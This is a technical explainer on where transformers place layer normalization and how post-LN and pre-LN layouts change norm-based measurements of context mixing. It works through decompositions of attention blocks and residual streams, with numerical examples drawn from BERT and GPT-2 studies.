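# Post-LN and pre-LN transformers: how the placement of layer normalization changes measured context mixing

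## Where transformers normalize, and what context mixing means

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, is a transformer, and so are the GPT and LLaMA families of text generators. The network holds one vector per token, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the old ones. Part of a token's new vector comes from the other tokens in the sequence, and researchers call this part context mixing. Its measured size depends on where in the layer the network normalizes its vectors, which means bringing them to a standard scale.

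A layer contains two sublayers. Attention is the only one through which information passes from one token's vector to another's. For token $i$, each attention head (a layer of BERT-base has twelve of them, side by side) compares $x_i$ with the vector $x_j$ of every token it may draw on and computes weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head also turns each $x_j$ into a value vector $x_jW_V + b_V$, adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, and multiplies the sum by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection. The projection is linear, so one can just as well apply it to each value vector before adding. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore write the output of a head as

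$$\text{Attn}(x_i) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O ,$$

and the whole sublayer adds up one such sum per head.

The feed-forward sublayer computes $\text{FF}(z) = g(zW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. It processes each token's vector separately, so it cannot bring in anything new from the context. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* that it can still change the proportions of what attention has already mixed in.

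The layer adds each sublayer's output, called the update, to the token's existing vector. This addition is the residual connection, and the running vector that accumulates the updates is the residual stream.

### Normalization and its two placements

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation now known as LN, a year before the transformer existed and mainly with recurrent networks in view. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

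$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac1d\sum_k x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and the network learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$. Before the gain and bias are applied, LN turns the vector $(2, 4, 4, 6)$, which has mean 4 and standard deviation 1.41, into $(-1.41, 0, 0, 1.41)$. Every vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ at this stage, which is 2 in this example and 27.7 in BERT-base, where vectors have 768 coordinates. Multiplying the input by ten also multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ten, so the output doesn't change.

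Most recent models use a cheaper variant. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, conjectured that LN works because it cancels scale and that subtracting the mean is dispensable. Their RMSNorm is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k x_k^2},$$

and it coincides with LN (bias aside) when the mean of $x$ is zero. It turns $(2,4,4,6)$ into $(0.47, 0.94, 0.94, 1.41)$, again of length 2. For the purposes of placement the two operations behave alike, and "LN" below covers both unless the mean matters.

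The original transformer normalizes after the residual addition. This is the post-LN layout, and a layer computes

$$h = \text{LN}(x + \text{Attn}(x)), \qquad x' = \text{LN}(h + \text{FF}(h)).$$

In the pre-LN layout, LN acts only on what the sublayer reads:

$$h = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x' = h + \text{FF}(\text{LN}(h)).$$

A pre-LN layer does not normalize the residual stream itself. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) explains that pre-LN models therefore apply one more LN after the last layer to control the magnitude of the final vector, just before the output layer turns it into predictions. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the prediction depends on the direction of the final vector and not on its length.

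One might take the equations to mean that sublayers work on normalized input in one layout and on raw input in the other. That would be a mistake. In a post-LN network the vector that enters a sublayer has just come out of the preceding LN. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, make this visible by moving the point at which one step ends and the next begins. Write $z$ for the sum before LN acts on it and $F$ for either sublayer, and the post-LN step becomes

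$$z' = \text{LN}(z) + F(\text{LN}(z)),$$

against $x' = x + F(\text{LN}(x))$ for pre-LN. The second term is the same in both. What differs is the first term, the residual connection, which carries a normalized vector in post-LN and keeps whatever length the stream has accumulated in pre-LN.

Researchers moved from post-LN to pre-LN for reasons related to training. Post-LN models need a warm-up, a phase in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-LN model to translate German into English and got a BLEU score (overlap with reference translations) of about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without. Their pre-LN models did not need warm-up. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an influential 2019 comparison by Nguyen and Salazar favored pre-LN in most settings but post-LN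 for translation with plentiful data. Pre-LN still became the default for large language models, though work on post-LN continues, including Chen and Wei's modified version.

The most convenient list for current open-weight models is in *LayerRoPE* by Srivastava and Kanan (2026), who examined the normalization weights of 16 of them.

| Layout | Models | Classification from |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Original transformer, BERT | Xiong and colleagues |
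| Post-LN | RoBERTa | Kobayashi and colleagues |
| Pre-LN | GPT-2 (117M), OPT (125M) | Kobayashi and colleagues |
| Pre-LN | GPT-3, PaLM | Chen and Wei |
| Pre-LN | LLaMA 1 to 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 to Qwen3.5, Gemma 7B, GPT-OSS 20B, Phi-2, Pythia 2.8B | Srivastava and Kanan |

Some models fit neither row. Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer, and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output. Srivastava and Kanan call OLMo 2 "Post-Norm", but say in a footnote that its LN acts before the residual addition, so its residual stream is as unnormalized as a pre-LN model's.

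### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights are the obvious measure of context mixing, but they don't reliably show how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. If token $i$ gives 95% of its weight to other tokens, it does not necessarily take 95% of its new vector from them, for two reasons.

A large attention weight can have little effect because the vector it multiplies may be short. BERT's input, for example, contains a special separator token that marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that the separator receives very large attention weights, but that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions of masked words. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on the same 992 Wikipedia sequences and measured the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, instead of the weight $\alpha$.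 By this measure, the separator contributes little, because its vector $f(x)$ tends to be short where its weight is large. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ is −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits Clark and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add.

Averaged over heads, the standard deviation of $\|f(x)\|$ is 22% of its mean, so the correction to the attention weight of an ordinary word is typically moderate. Rarer words have longer vectors (the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and $\|f(x)\|$ is 0.75), while attention weights are almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). An analysis of weights alone therefore misses that common words contribute less at the same attention weight.

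Length may be only another convention, with no guarantee that a longer vector matters more. Kobayashi and colleagues partly address this concern using machine translation, where reference alignments that pair each word of a sentence with its counterpart in the translation provide a standard outside the model. They trained German-to-English transformers, extracted alignments from the attention between the two languages, and found that lengths gave more accurate alignments than weights. This is decent evidence that length tracks something real inside one attention sublayer, but it does not settle whether lengths remain comparable across layers or between models.

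The inference also leaves out the residual connection. The layer adds the attention output to the old $x_i$, so $x_i$ is still part of the result even if token $i$ gives itself an attention weight of zero. An attention map would, in that case, show a vector built entirely from context. This omission matters in BERT and RoBERTa. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) found that the residual connection in these models carries much larger vectors than attention produces.

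### Norm-based analysis and the context-mixing ratio

The remedy for both faults is to follow the vectors themselves. Norm-based analysis writes an output as a sum with one vector for each source token,

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j F_i(x_j) + b ,$$

and takes the norm $\|F_i(x_j)\|$, the Euclidean length, as the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$. The bias term $b$ belongs to no token, and the 2021 paper leaves it out of the count. For attention alone, $F_i(x_j)$ is just $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, summed over heads. The residual connection adds $x_i$ to the term for $j = i$. LN is more awkward, since its standard deviation depends on the whole sum; the usual way out is to keep the standard deviation at its observed value while splitting up the rest.

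To get a single number per token, Kobayashi and colleagues collect the terms into two vectors. The context part $c_i$ is the sum of $F_i(x_j)$ over all other tokens $j \neq i$. The own part $s_i$ is $F_i(x_i)$, which includes both what the token takes from itself through attention and what the residual connection carries forward. The context-mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|s_i\|}.$$

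It runs from 0, where nothing comes from context, to 1, where everything does. The 2021 paper applies it to the attention sublayer, including the residual connection and LN. The paper leaves out the feed-forward sublayer, whose nonlinear function does not split into a sum in this way.

The ratio depends on the lengths of the own part and the context part, but not on the angle between them. In a two-dimensional example, the own part $s = (0, 4)$ has length 4 and the context part $c = (0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1, so the ratio is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. Their sum is $(0.6, 4.8)$, which points about 7 degrees away from $s$. If the context part is $(0, 1)$ instead, the ratio is still 0.2, but the sum $(0, 5)$ has exactly the same direction as $s$, and an RMSNorm applied next would erase the difference. The ratio is also 0.2 if the context part is $(0, -1)$, although the context then cancels a quarter of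 the token's own vector. Because the ratio uses the length of the summed context, large and opposite contributions from two tokens can leave a context part of zero.

### What a difference between layouts could mean

If this ratio is much lower for a pre-LN model than for a post-LN model, the difference could reflect what the models do or the units in which each is measured.

Multiplying all the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and all the updates of a pre-LN model by ten doesn't change its predictions. Each LN, including the final one, cancels the factor, up to a tiny constant that implementations add to $\sigma$. Every norm in the residual stream grows tenfold, but the ratios between norms stay the same. A vector's length in a pre-LN model is therefore meaningful only relative to other lengths.

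The result changes if only the stream is longer. Suppose the own part in the example comes entirely through the residual connection, and the stream arrives at this layer ten times as long for every token. LN removes the factor of ten before attention, so the context part still has length 1, but the own part now has length 40. The ratio drops from 0.2 to 0.024. At least part of this drop is real, because the same update now turns the vector by less than one degree instead of seven, and later sublayers receive almost the same input as they would without it. The stream tends to grow with depth in pre-LN models, whereas in post-LN models the preceding LN resets the scale, so length does not accumulate across layers.

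The learned gain gives a reason to doubt the measurement itself, because the same vectors in the same model can give different ratios before and after the gain. In a post-LN model one usually computes the ratio after LN, when the gain has already rescaled the coordinates by different amounts. In a pre-LN model one computes it on the raw stream, before the next LN applies its gain. If that next gain is $(1, 0.1)$, the two parts in the example become $(0, 0.4)$ and $(0.6, 0.08)$, up to a common factor that cancels, and their ratio is 0.60, compared with 0.2 before the gain.

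The obvious models to compare also differ in how they were trained. In the table above, BERT and RoBERTa are post-LN and learned to fill in masked words using the whole sentence, whereas GPT-2 and its successors are pre-LN and learned to predict the next word from the preceding ones. A difference in measured context mixing between BERT and GPT-2 might therefore come from the training task or the restriction to earlier tokens, rather than from where they normalize.

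## Decomposing one attention block under each placement

An attention block consists of the attention sublayer with its residual connection and LN. In both layouts, the block's output is a sum of vectors, one per source token. The layouts differ in which standard deviation divides each vector, and this difference largely determines how the context-mixing ratio behaves.

### Post-LN: one standard deviation for the whole sum

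The post-LN block computes $\text{LN}(x_i + \text{Attn}(x_i))$. Kobayashi and colleagues took it apart in 2021, starting with attention, which is already a sum. Write $f^h$ for the function $f$ of head $h$, and collect what token $i$ receives from token $j$ through all heads:

$$a_{ij} = \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j), \qquad \text{Attn}(x_i) = \sum_j a_{ij}.$$

The residual vector $x_i$ joins $a_{ii}$, and the vector that enters LN is

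$$y_i = u_i + v_i, \qquad u_i = \sum_{j\neq i} a_{ij}, \qquad v_i = a_{ii} + x_i,$$

with everything from context in $u_i$ and everything from the token itself in $v_i$.

It remains to carry LN through the sum. LN as a whole is not linear, because its standard deviation depends on the complete vector. The mean is linear, however: the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The numerator of LN therefore splits into parts, and the denominator is a single number that all parts share:

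$$\text{LN}(y_i) = \underbrace{\frac{u_i - \mu(u_i)}{\sigma(y_i)}\odot\gamma}_{c_i} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{v_i - \mu(v_i)}{\sigma(y_i)}\odot\gamma}_{s_i} \;+\; \beta .$$

Kobayashi and colleagues call this the "distributive law" of LN. The same step further splits $c_i$ into one vector for each of the other tokens.

The earlier vector $(2,4,4,6)$, whose standard deviation is 1.41, could be the sum of an own part $(2,3,5,6)$ and a context part $(0,1,-1,0)$. The own part has mean 4 and the context part has mean 0. Subtracting these means and dividing both parts by 1.41 gives $(-1.41,-0.71,0.71,1.41)$ and $(0,0.71,-0.71,0)$, which add up to $(-1.41,0,0,1.41)$, the LN of the full vector. Dividing each part by its own standard deviation instead would give both parts length 2, whatever their original lengths, and their sum would no longer be the output.

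Since $\sigma(y_i)$ divides both $c_i$ and $s_i$, it drops out of the context-mixing ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\|\gamma\odot(u_i-\mu(u_i))\|}{\|\gamma\odot(u_i-\mu(u_i))\| + \|\gamma\odot(v_i-\mu(v_i))\|}.$$

So dividing by the standard deviation has no effect on the ratio of the block where it occurs. LN can change that ratio only by subtracting the mean and applying the gain. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) separates these operations from the division by writing $\text{LN}(u)$ as $\frac{1}{\sigma(u)}\mathbf{L}u + \beta$, where the matrix $\mathbf{L}$ subtracts the mean and then multiplies each coordinate by its gain. After training, $\mathbf{L}$ is the same for every token, and only the factor $1/\sigma(u)$ varies with the input.

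In the four-dimensional example, mean subtraction raises the ratio from 14% to 31% because most of the own part's length lies in its mean. Such a case should be rare in a real model. Subtracting the mean removes a vector's component along the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, and a randomly oriented vector in 768 dimensions has on average only 1/768 of its squared length in that direction. When LN does change a measured ratio, the gain is therefore the likelier cause. In BERT-base, including LN in the calculation lowers the mean ratio from 22.3% to 18.8%, which Kobayashi and colleagues attribute to gains that shrink the attention output relative to the residual. The gain does not always have this effect. In RoBERTa-large, including LN barely changes the ratio, from 19.8% to 19.7%.

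With RMSNorm in place of LN, the mean subtraction disappears from every formula and the gain alone can affect the ratio.

### Pre-LN: a standard deviation for each source

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, adapted the derivation to pre-LN language models such as GPT-2. Here LN acts on each source vector before attention reads it. With the biases written out, the block computes

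$$h_i = x_i + \sum_j \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\left(\text{LN}(x_j)W_V^h + b_V^h\right)W_O^h + b_O ,$$

where $b_O$ is a bias that the output projection adds at the end, and where $j$ runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it. Substituting the definition of LN gives the vector that token $j$ contributes to the update:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\left(\left[\frac{x_j-\mu(x_j)}{\sigma(x_j)}\odot\gamma\right]W_V^h + \beta W_V^h + b_V^h\right)W_O^h .$$

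Ferrando and colleagues fold the centering, the division and the gain into a single matrix. They index it only by layer, but it also varies by token because it contains $1/\sigma(x_j)$.

Their own use for these vectors was to work out how much each token adds to the score of a candidate next word, a calculation that does not compare the vectors with the residual. Context mixing does require that comparison. Applying the 2021 definition to the pre-LN sum gives

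$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}, \qquad s_i = x_i + p_{ii}.$$

No common factor cancels in this sum, because each source vector is divided by its own $\sigma(x_j)$ and the residual $x_i$ is not divided at all. Suppose the residual streams of two source tokens have zero mean and point in the same direction, but one has length 50 and the other has length 500. Attention receives identical vectors from them, so their contributions can differ only through the attention weights. The token's own vector enters $s_i$ twice, once through attention after normalization and once through the residual connection at its full length.

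In a post-LN block, attention also takes normalized vectors as input, but the residual connection carries the same vectors, so the context and residual parts start from the same scale. In a pre-LN block, the scale of the context part depends on the gain, the weight matrices and the attention weights, while the scale of the residual depends on everything that earlier layers have added to it. The ratio therefore divides the size of the context part by a sum that the residual may dominate.

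### Where the biases go

A bias is a constant vector, and an analyst has to decide whether to attribute it to any token. In the post-LN formula, the LN bias $\beta$ is outside the sum and counts toward neither part, because LN adds it once, after everything else.

In the pre-LN block, LN adds $\beta$ to each source vector before the value projection. The bias then passes through $W_V$ and $W_O$, and attention multiplies it by $\alpha_{ij}$ along with the rest of the source's vector. Ferrando and colleagues accordingly keep it inside the token's term, together with the value bias $b_V$:

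$$\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\,\theta^h, \qquad \theta^h = (\beta W_V^h + b_V^h)W_O^h .$$

Only the output bias $b_O$ stays outside.

This assignment is a choice, because the bias can also be taken out of the sum without changing the output. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so the bias vectors of all sources add up to $\sum_h \theta^h$, which is the same for every token and every attention pattern. Kobayashi and colleagues took the value bias out in 2023, although their 2021 formulas had left it inside each source's term. The choice affects the ratio. If every head places 97% of a token's attention weight on other tokens, then 97% of the constant vector counts as context when the bias stays in the sources' terms, and none of it does when the bias is taken out. Taking it out seems preferable for a measure of context mixing, since a vector that is the same for every possible context carries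 no information about the particular context.

The two layouts also differ less than they appear to in the formulas. In a post-LN network, the $\beta$ of one LN becomes part of the vectors $x_j$ that the next block takes as input. It is therefore also multiplied by a value matrix and weighted by attention, but the formula includes it in $x_j$. RMSNorm usually has no bias, and in models that use it the question concerns only $b_V$.

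### Whether to count the LN that follows

A pre-LN attention block ends with the residual addition, and the next LN belongs to the feed-forward sublayer. A ratio measured at the end of the block therefore leaves out that LN's gain, which can change the ratio considerably, as the two-dimensional example in the previous section showed.

The alternative is to extend the pre-LN calculation by one step and apply the next LN to $h_i$, using the same algebra as in the post-LN case. All terms share the divisor $\sigma(h_i)$, which cancels, so the ratio changes only through that LN's mean subtraction and gain. Including the LN makes the two layouts more alike in form, but the shared division does not shorten a long residual relative to the context part.

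Kobayashi and colleagues include this step for GPT-2 and OPT in their 2023 paper. To compare whole layers from the same point, they likewise carry the calculation for GPT-2 through the first LN of the next layer. They also measured how much an LN changes the map of contributions, the table that lists the norm for every pair of source and target tokens. For GPT-2, they compared the maps before and after the LN that follows the attention block. One minus the rank correlation between the maps averaged 0.38 across layers, where 0 would mean an identical ranking. For the second LN of a BERT-base layer, the figure was 0.27. The choice of whether to include the LN therefore matters, though 0.38 probably overstates its importance for the ratio. The ranking covers all target tokens, and each target has its own $\sigma(h_i)$, so the division can reorder entries that belong to different targets without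 changing any token's ratio.

Whether to include the LN in a pre-LN decomposition depends on what is being measured. The feed-forward sublayer receives $\text{LN}(h_i)$, so a measure of how much context reaches that sublayer should include the LN. The residual stream carries $h_i$ itself onward, and later sublayers receive it through other LNs with other gains. Because no single LN represents all of these, the raw sum is the more neutral choice for measuring what the stream contains. Post-LN models don't have this problem because the next sublayer and the next residual connection receive the same vector.

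### A numerical example

Idealized numbers show how large the effect of the residual can be. Let vectors have 768 coordinates with mean zero, let every gain be one and every bias zero, and ignore what a token takes from itself through attention. In the post-LN network the residual then has norm $\sqrt{768} = 27.7$, because it has just come out of an LN. Let the context term have norm 8. The ratio is

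$$\frac{8}{8+27.7} = 22\%.$$

Now put the same attention sublayer into a pre-LN network in which the stream has grown to norm 229 (trained pre-LN models do show such growth, for reasons that a later section takes up). LN still gives attention source vectors of norm 27.7. If these have the same directions as before and the attention weights are also the same, the context term again has norm 8. But the ratio is now

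$$\frac{8}{8+229} = 3.4\%.$$

To bring it back to 22%, the layer would have to write a context term of norm $229 \times 8/27.7 \approx 66$.

The table also gives two quantities. The first is the angle by which the context term turns the token's vector, assuming the two are orthogonal. The second is the norm of the context term after the next LN, which in the post-LN case is the block's own LN.

| Case | Norm of residual | Norm of context term | Ratio | Turn | Context term after LN |
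|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 27.7 | 8 | 22% | 16° | 7.7 |
| Pre-LN, same context term | 229 | 8 | 3.4% | 2° | 0.97 |
| Pre-LN, larger context term | 229 | 66 | 22% | 16° | 7.7 |

The ratio in the second row is still low after the next LN, where the context term is only an eighth as long as in the post-LN network. The low ratio does not establish that attention itself does less. In this example, attention's input vectors and its update are as long in the second row as in the first.

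A pre-LN layer could not easily produce the term of norm 66. Suppose for simplicity that all heads attend alike. The output of attention is then a weighted average of the transformed source vectors, and an average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it. The value and output matrices together would have to lengthen at least one source vector from 27.7 to 66, or 2.4 times. For comparison, Kobayashi and colleagues estimated this stretching for post-LN models. If $\lambda_k$ are the singular values of the combined transformation (its stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions), a vector of random direction changes in length by a factor of about

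$$\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The factor averages 0.88 over the layers of BERT-base, and its largest value in any layer is 1.05. These are estimates for random input, and the matrices may stretch actual token vectors more. The estimates still suggest that, for a pre-LN layer to mix as much as a BERT layer by this ratio, it would need weights on a different scale or extra length from the gain of its LN, which multiplies the source vectors before the value matrix is applied.

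The percentages also depend on the use of norms. Ferrando and colleagues raised two objections to that use in 2022. The outputs of an attention block tend to point in similar directions, whereas the vectors in the sum spread out much more widely, especially in early layers, so that a vector's orientation should count as well as its length. And a few coordinates in these models take disproportionately large values, which a Euclidean norm squares. They proposed to score a source by how close its vector lies to the block's output $y$. In place of the norm $\|T_j\|$ of a source's vector $T_j$, they use

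$$\max\left(0,\; \|y\| - \|y - T_j\|\right),$$

and divide it by the total over all sources. To limit the influence of large coordinates, their preferred version measures length by adding up the absolute values of the coordinates, and they also tested a Euclidean version.

If all the context in the example comes from a single token whose contribution is at right angles to the residual, the Euclidean version gives that token a share of 5.1% in the post-LN case and 0.06% in the pre-LN case. The longer residual therefore reduces the context share by a factor of about 80, while it reduces the norm ratio by a factor of less than seven. Both measures change in the same direction, but the size of the gap between the layouts depends partly on the measure.

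### What "exact" means

Kobayashi and colleagues describe their decomposition as "without any approximation". This is correct in that the vectors for all tokens and the biases sum exactly to the block's output. But a token's vector is not necessarily what the output would lose without that token.

Every vector in the post-LN sum is divided by the standard deviation $\sigma(y_i)$, which depends on all tokens. To read one vector as the effect of one token, an analyst therefore has to assume fixed normalization statistics, which means holding $\sigma(y_i)$ at its observed value while imagining the other tokens absent.

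The post-LN example shows when the assumption causes errors. When the context term is at right angles to the residual, its norm after LN is 7.7. Removing the context and letting LN recompute its standard deviation moves the output by 7.8, so the decomposition gets the size of the effect nearly right. If the context term instead points in the same direction as the residual, the sum has norm 35.7, LN scales it back to 27.7, and the decomposition credits the context with 6.2 of this. But LN would have produced the same output without the context, so the true effect is zero, even though the parts still add up exactly. Intervention experiments are needed to measure how large such errors are in trained models.

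The decomposition also holds the attention weights fixed, even though they come from comparisons between token vectors and removing a token would redistribute its weight among the rest. This assumption applies equally to both layouts.

In a pre-LN block, the update can be divided among source tokens without holding the normalization statistics fixed, because $\text{LN}(x_j)$ depends on $x_j$ and no other token. Ferrando and colleagues treat $\sigma(x_j)$ "as a constant" for a different purpose, which is to make the contribution a linear function of $x_j$ plus a constant. That form is needed to divide $x_j$ itself into parts, such as the original embedding and the updates of earlier layers. But the assumption misdescribes what happens when $x_j$ changes in length. If $x_j$ doubles, the linear part of its contribution doubles under the assumption, while the actual LN cancels the change. An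 analyst who includes the LN after the pre-LN block divides all terms by $\sigma(h_i)$, and so must treat $\sigma(h_i)$ as fixed, just as for post-LN.

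## Tracing contributions through many layers

When attention adds a vector to a token in the second layer of BERT-base, ten more layers follow before the output. In a post-LN network, every later LN rescales that vector. In a pre-LN network, the vector stays in the residual stream at its original length, and only the final LN rescales it. How much of an early contribution remains in the output therefore depends on where LN is placed, even if all updates have the same size.

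### The post-LN formula

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, derived what happens to each vector on its way through a post-LN encoder. Number the sublayers from 1 to $\Lambda$, so that a network with $L$ layers has $\Lambda = 2L$ of them, with attention at the odd numbers and the feed-forward sublayers at the even ones. For a given token, sublayer $\lambda$ adds its output $S_\lambda$ to the old vector, and LN normalizes the sum:

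$$x_\lambda = \frac{\gamma_\lambda}{\sigma_\lambda}\odot\left(x_{\lambda-1} + S_\lambda - \mu_\lambda\mathbf{1}\right) + \beta_\lambda ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. LN multiplies the old vector and the update by the same factor $\gamma_\lambda/\sigma_\lambda$. The next LN multiplies both again by its own factor, and so does every LN after it. Write $G_\lambda$ for the product of these factors from LN number $\lambda$ to the last:

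$$G_\lambda = \frac{\gamma_\lambda\odot\gamma_{\lambda+1}\odot\cdots\odot\gamma_\Lambda}{\sigma_\lambda\,\sigma_{\lambda+1}\cdots\sigma_\Lambda}.$$

The final vector is then a sum of four terms, for the input, attention, the feed-forward sublayers and the biases:

$$e = e^{\text{in}} + e^{\text{att}} + e^{\text{ff}} + e^{\text{bias}},$$

$$e^{\text{in}} = G_1\odot x_0, \qquad e^{\text{att}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} G_{2l-1}\odot\text{Attn}^l, \qquad e^{\text{ff}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} G_{2l}\odot\text{FF}^l,$$

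$$e^{\text{bias}} = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{\Lambda}\Big[\,G_{\lambda+1}\odot\beta_\lambda + G_\lambda\odot(b_\lambda - \mu_\lambda\mathbf{1})\Big].$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's embedding, $\text{Attn}^l$ and $\text{FF}^l$ are the sublayer outputs of layer $l$ without their biases, $b_\lambda$ collects those biases, and $G_{\Lambda+1}$ equals one. BERT also normalizes the embedding before the first layer, which adds one more factor. In BERT-base, the attention output of the first layer passes through 24 LNs, and the feed-forward output of the last layer passes through one.

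The four terms sum to the actual output vectors to within $10^{-7}$. The bias term also includes the means that the LNs subtract, which vary with the input, whereas the single-block decomposition subtracted each part's own mean from that part.

Mickus and colleagues also warn that the terms are not independent, so reading a term as an effect again requires assuming fixed normalization statistics. The feed-forward term also can't be divided further among source tokens. Mickus and colleagues fitted a linear map to each feed-forward sublayer of BERT-base, which left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained.

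### The pre-LN sum

The pre-LN counterpart is much shorter, because no LN acts on the stream between the layers. With the biases now included in the updates, the last state of the stream is

$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{Attn}^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{FF}^l .$$

A language model turns this vector into one score, or logit, for each word $w$ in its vocabulary, by multiplying it with a column $U_w$ of the output matrix. In 2023 Ferrando and colleagues used the fact that this step is linear as well:

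$$\text{logit}_w = x^0U_w + \sum_{l}\text{Attn}^l\,U_w + \sum_{l}\text{FF}^l\,U_w .$$

Each attention update is itself a sum over source tokens, plus a bias. If $p^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the vector that token $j$ contributes to the update of token $i$ in layer $l$, it changes the logit by

$$\Delta\text{logit}^{\,l}_{w\leftarrow j} = p^{\,l}_{ij}\,U_w .$$

These formulas leave out the final LN. Its gain and centering are the same for all terms, so the output matrix can absorb them. Its divisor $\sigma(x^L)$ cancels in comparisons between terms, as in a single block. The post-LN formula instead has a separate factor $G_\lambda$ for each sublayer.

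The same formula can be applied to the difference between two logits. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small should prefer "has" to "have", and Ferrando and colleagues' full method, which also traces mixing in earlier layers, attributes this preference mainly to "report", the head of the subject. In sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", they found large updates in favor of the correct name in layers 10 and 11, where earlier work had found attention heads that copy names. But this formula, like the post-LN one, counts only the direct path. A vector from layer 2 may matter mostly because later sublayers use it to compute their own outputs, and the formula credits that effect to the later sublayers.

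### How fast early contributions fade

The difference between the layouts is clear in an idealized case with $n$ sublayers, where all gains are one and the updates are uncorrelated with one another and with the input. Each component then accounts for a share of the variance across coordinates, and the shares sum to one.

If each update in the post-LN network is as long as the normalized vector it is added to, the two each supply half the variance of their sum, and LN rescales the sum without changing these proportions. Each later update halves the share of everything before it. After $n$ sublayers, the input therefore accounts for $2^{-n}$ of the variance, and update $k$ accounts for $2^{-(n-k+1)}$. If the input and all updates in the pre-LN network have variance one, the sum has variance $n+1$, and the input and each update account for $1/(n+1)$ of it, whatever their position.

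With 24 sublayers, as in BERT-base, the input would keep 0.000006% in the post-LN network and 4% in the pre-LN network. Real post-LN models do not forget their input to anything like this extent. On 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, Mickus and colleagues measured an input term of 0.045 at the last layer of BERT-base, about 750,000 times the idealized value. Their measure is the normalized dot product

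$$\frac{e\cdot t}{\|e\|^2}$$

of a term $t$ with the whole vector $e$. Its values for the four terms add up to one, but it equals a share of variance only if the terms are uncorrelated, and it can even be negative. The comparison is therefore only illustrative.

Most of the gap probably arises because trained updates are shorter than the residual they are added to. If every update is $\rho$ times as long as the residual, each LN leaves what was already in the residual with a share of $1/(1+\rho^2)$ instead of one half. A share of 0.045 after 24 sublayers requires a $\rho$ of about 0.37. This is plausible because the mean context-mixing ratio in BERT-base, measured before LN, is 22.3%, which corresponds to a context part about 0.29 times as long as the token's own part.

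The table compares updates of equal size with updates of this smaller size. The pre-LN columns use updates whose length stays constant relative to the input embedding, but in trained models this relative length can vary.

| Component | Post-LN, equal sizes | Pre-LN, equal sizes | Post-LN, updates 0.37 as long | Pre-LN, updates 0.37 as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.000006% | 4% | 4.5% | 23% |
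| Update 1 | 0.000006% | 4% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Update 12 | 0.012% | 4% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Update 24 | 50% | 4% | 12% | 3.2% |

With smaller updates, the input's share differs between post-LN and pre-LN by a factor of five rather than by several orders of magnitude. Post-LN still gives late updates more weight than early ones.

### The four terms in BERT-base

The input term dominates the first layers of BERT-base and then declines. The attention term does not average above 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward term is 0.4 or more in most layers. The bias term reaches 23% of the output vector and is the largest of the four at layer 11. Because this term always combines the same 50 or so fixed vectors, it pushes all tokens toward one region of the space.

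Mickus and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward term is large partly because it passes through one fewer LN in each layer than attention does. As a rough check with the idealized numbers, the extra LN halves attention's variance when updates are as long as the residual, but reduces it by only 12% when they are 0.37 times as long. That smaller reduction seems too little to explain the observed difference, so the feed-forward updates are probably also longer or more closely aligned with the total.

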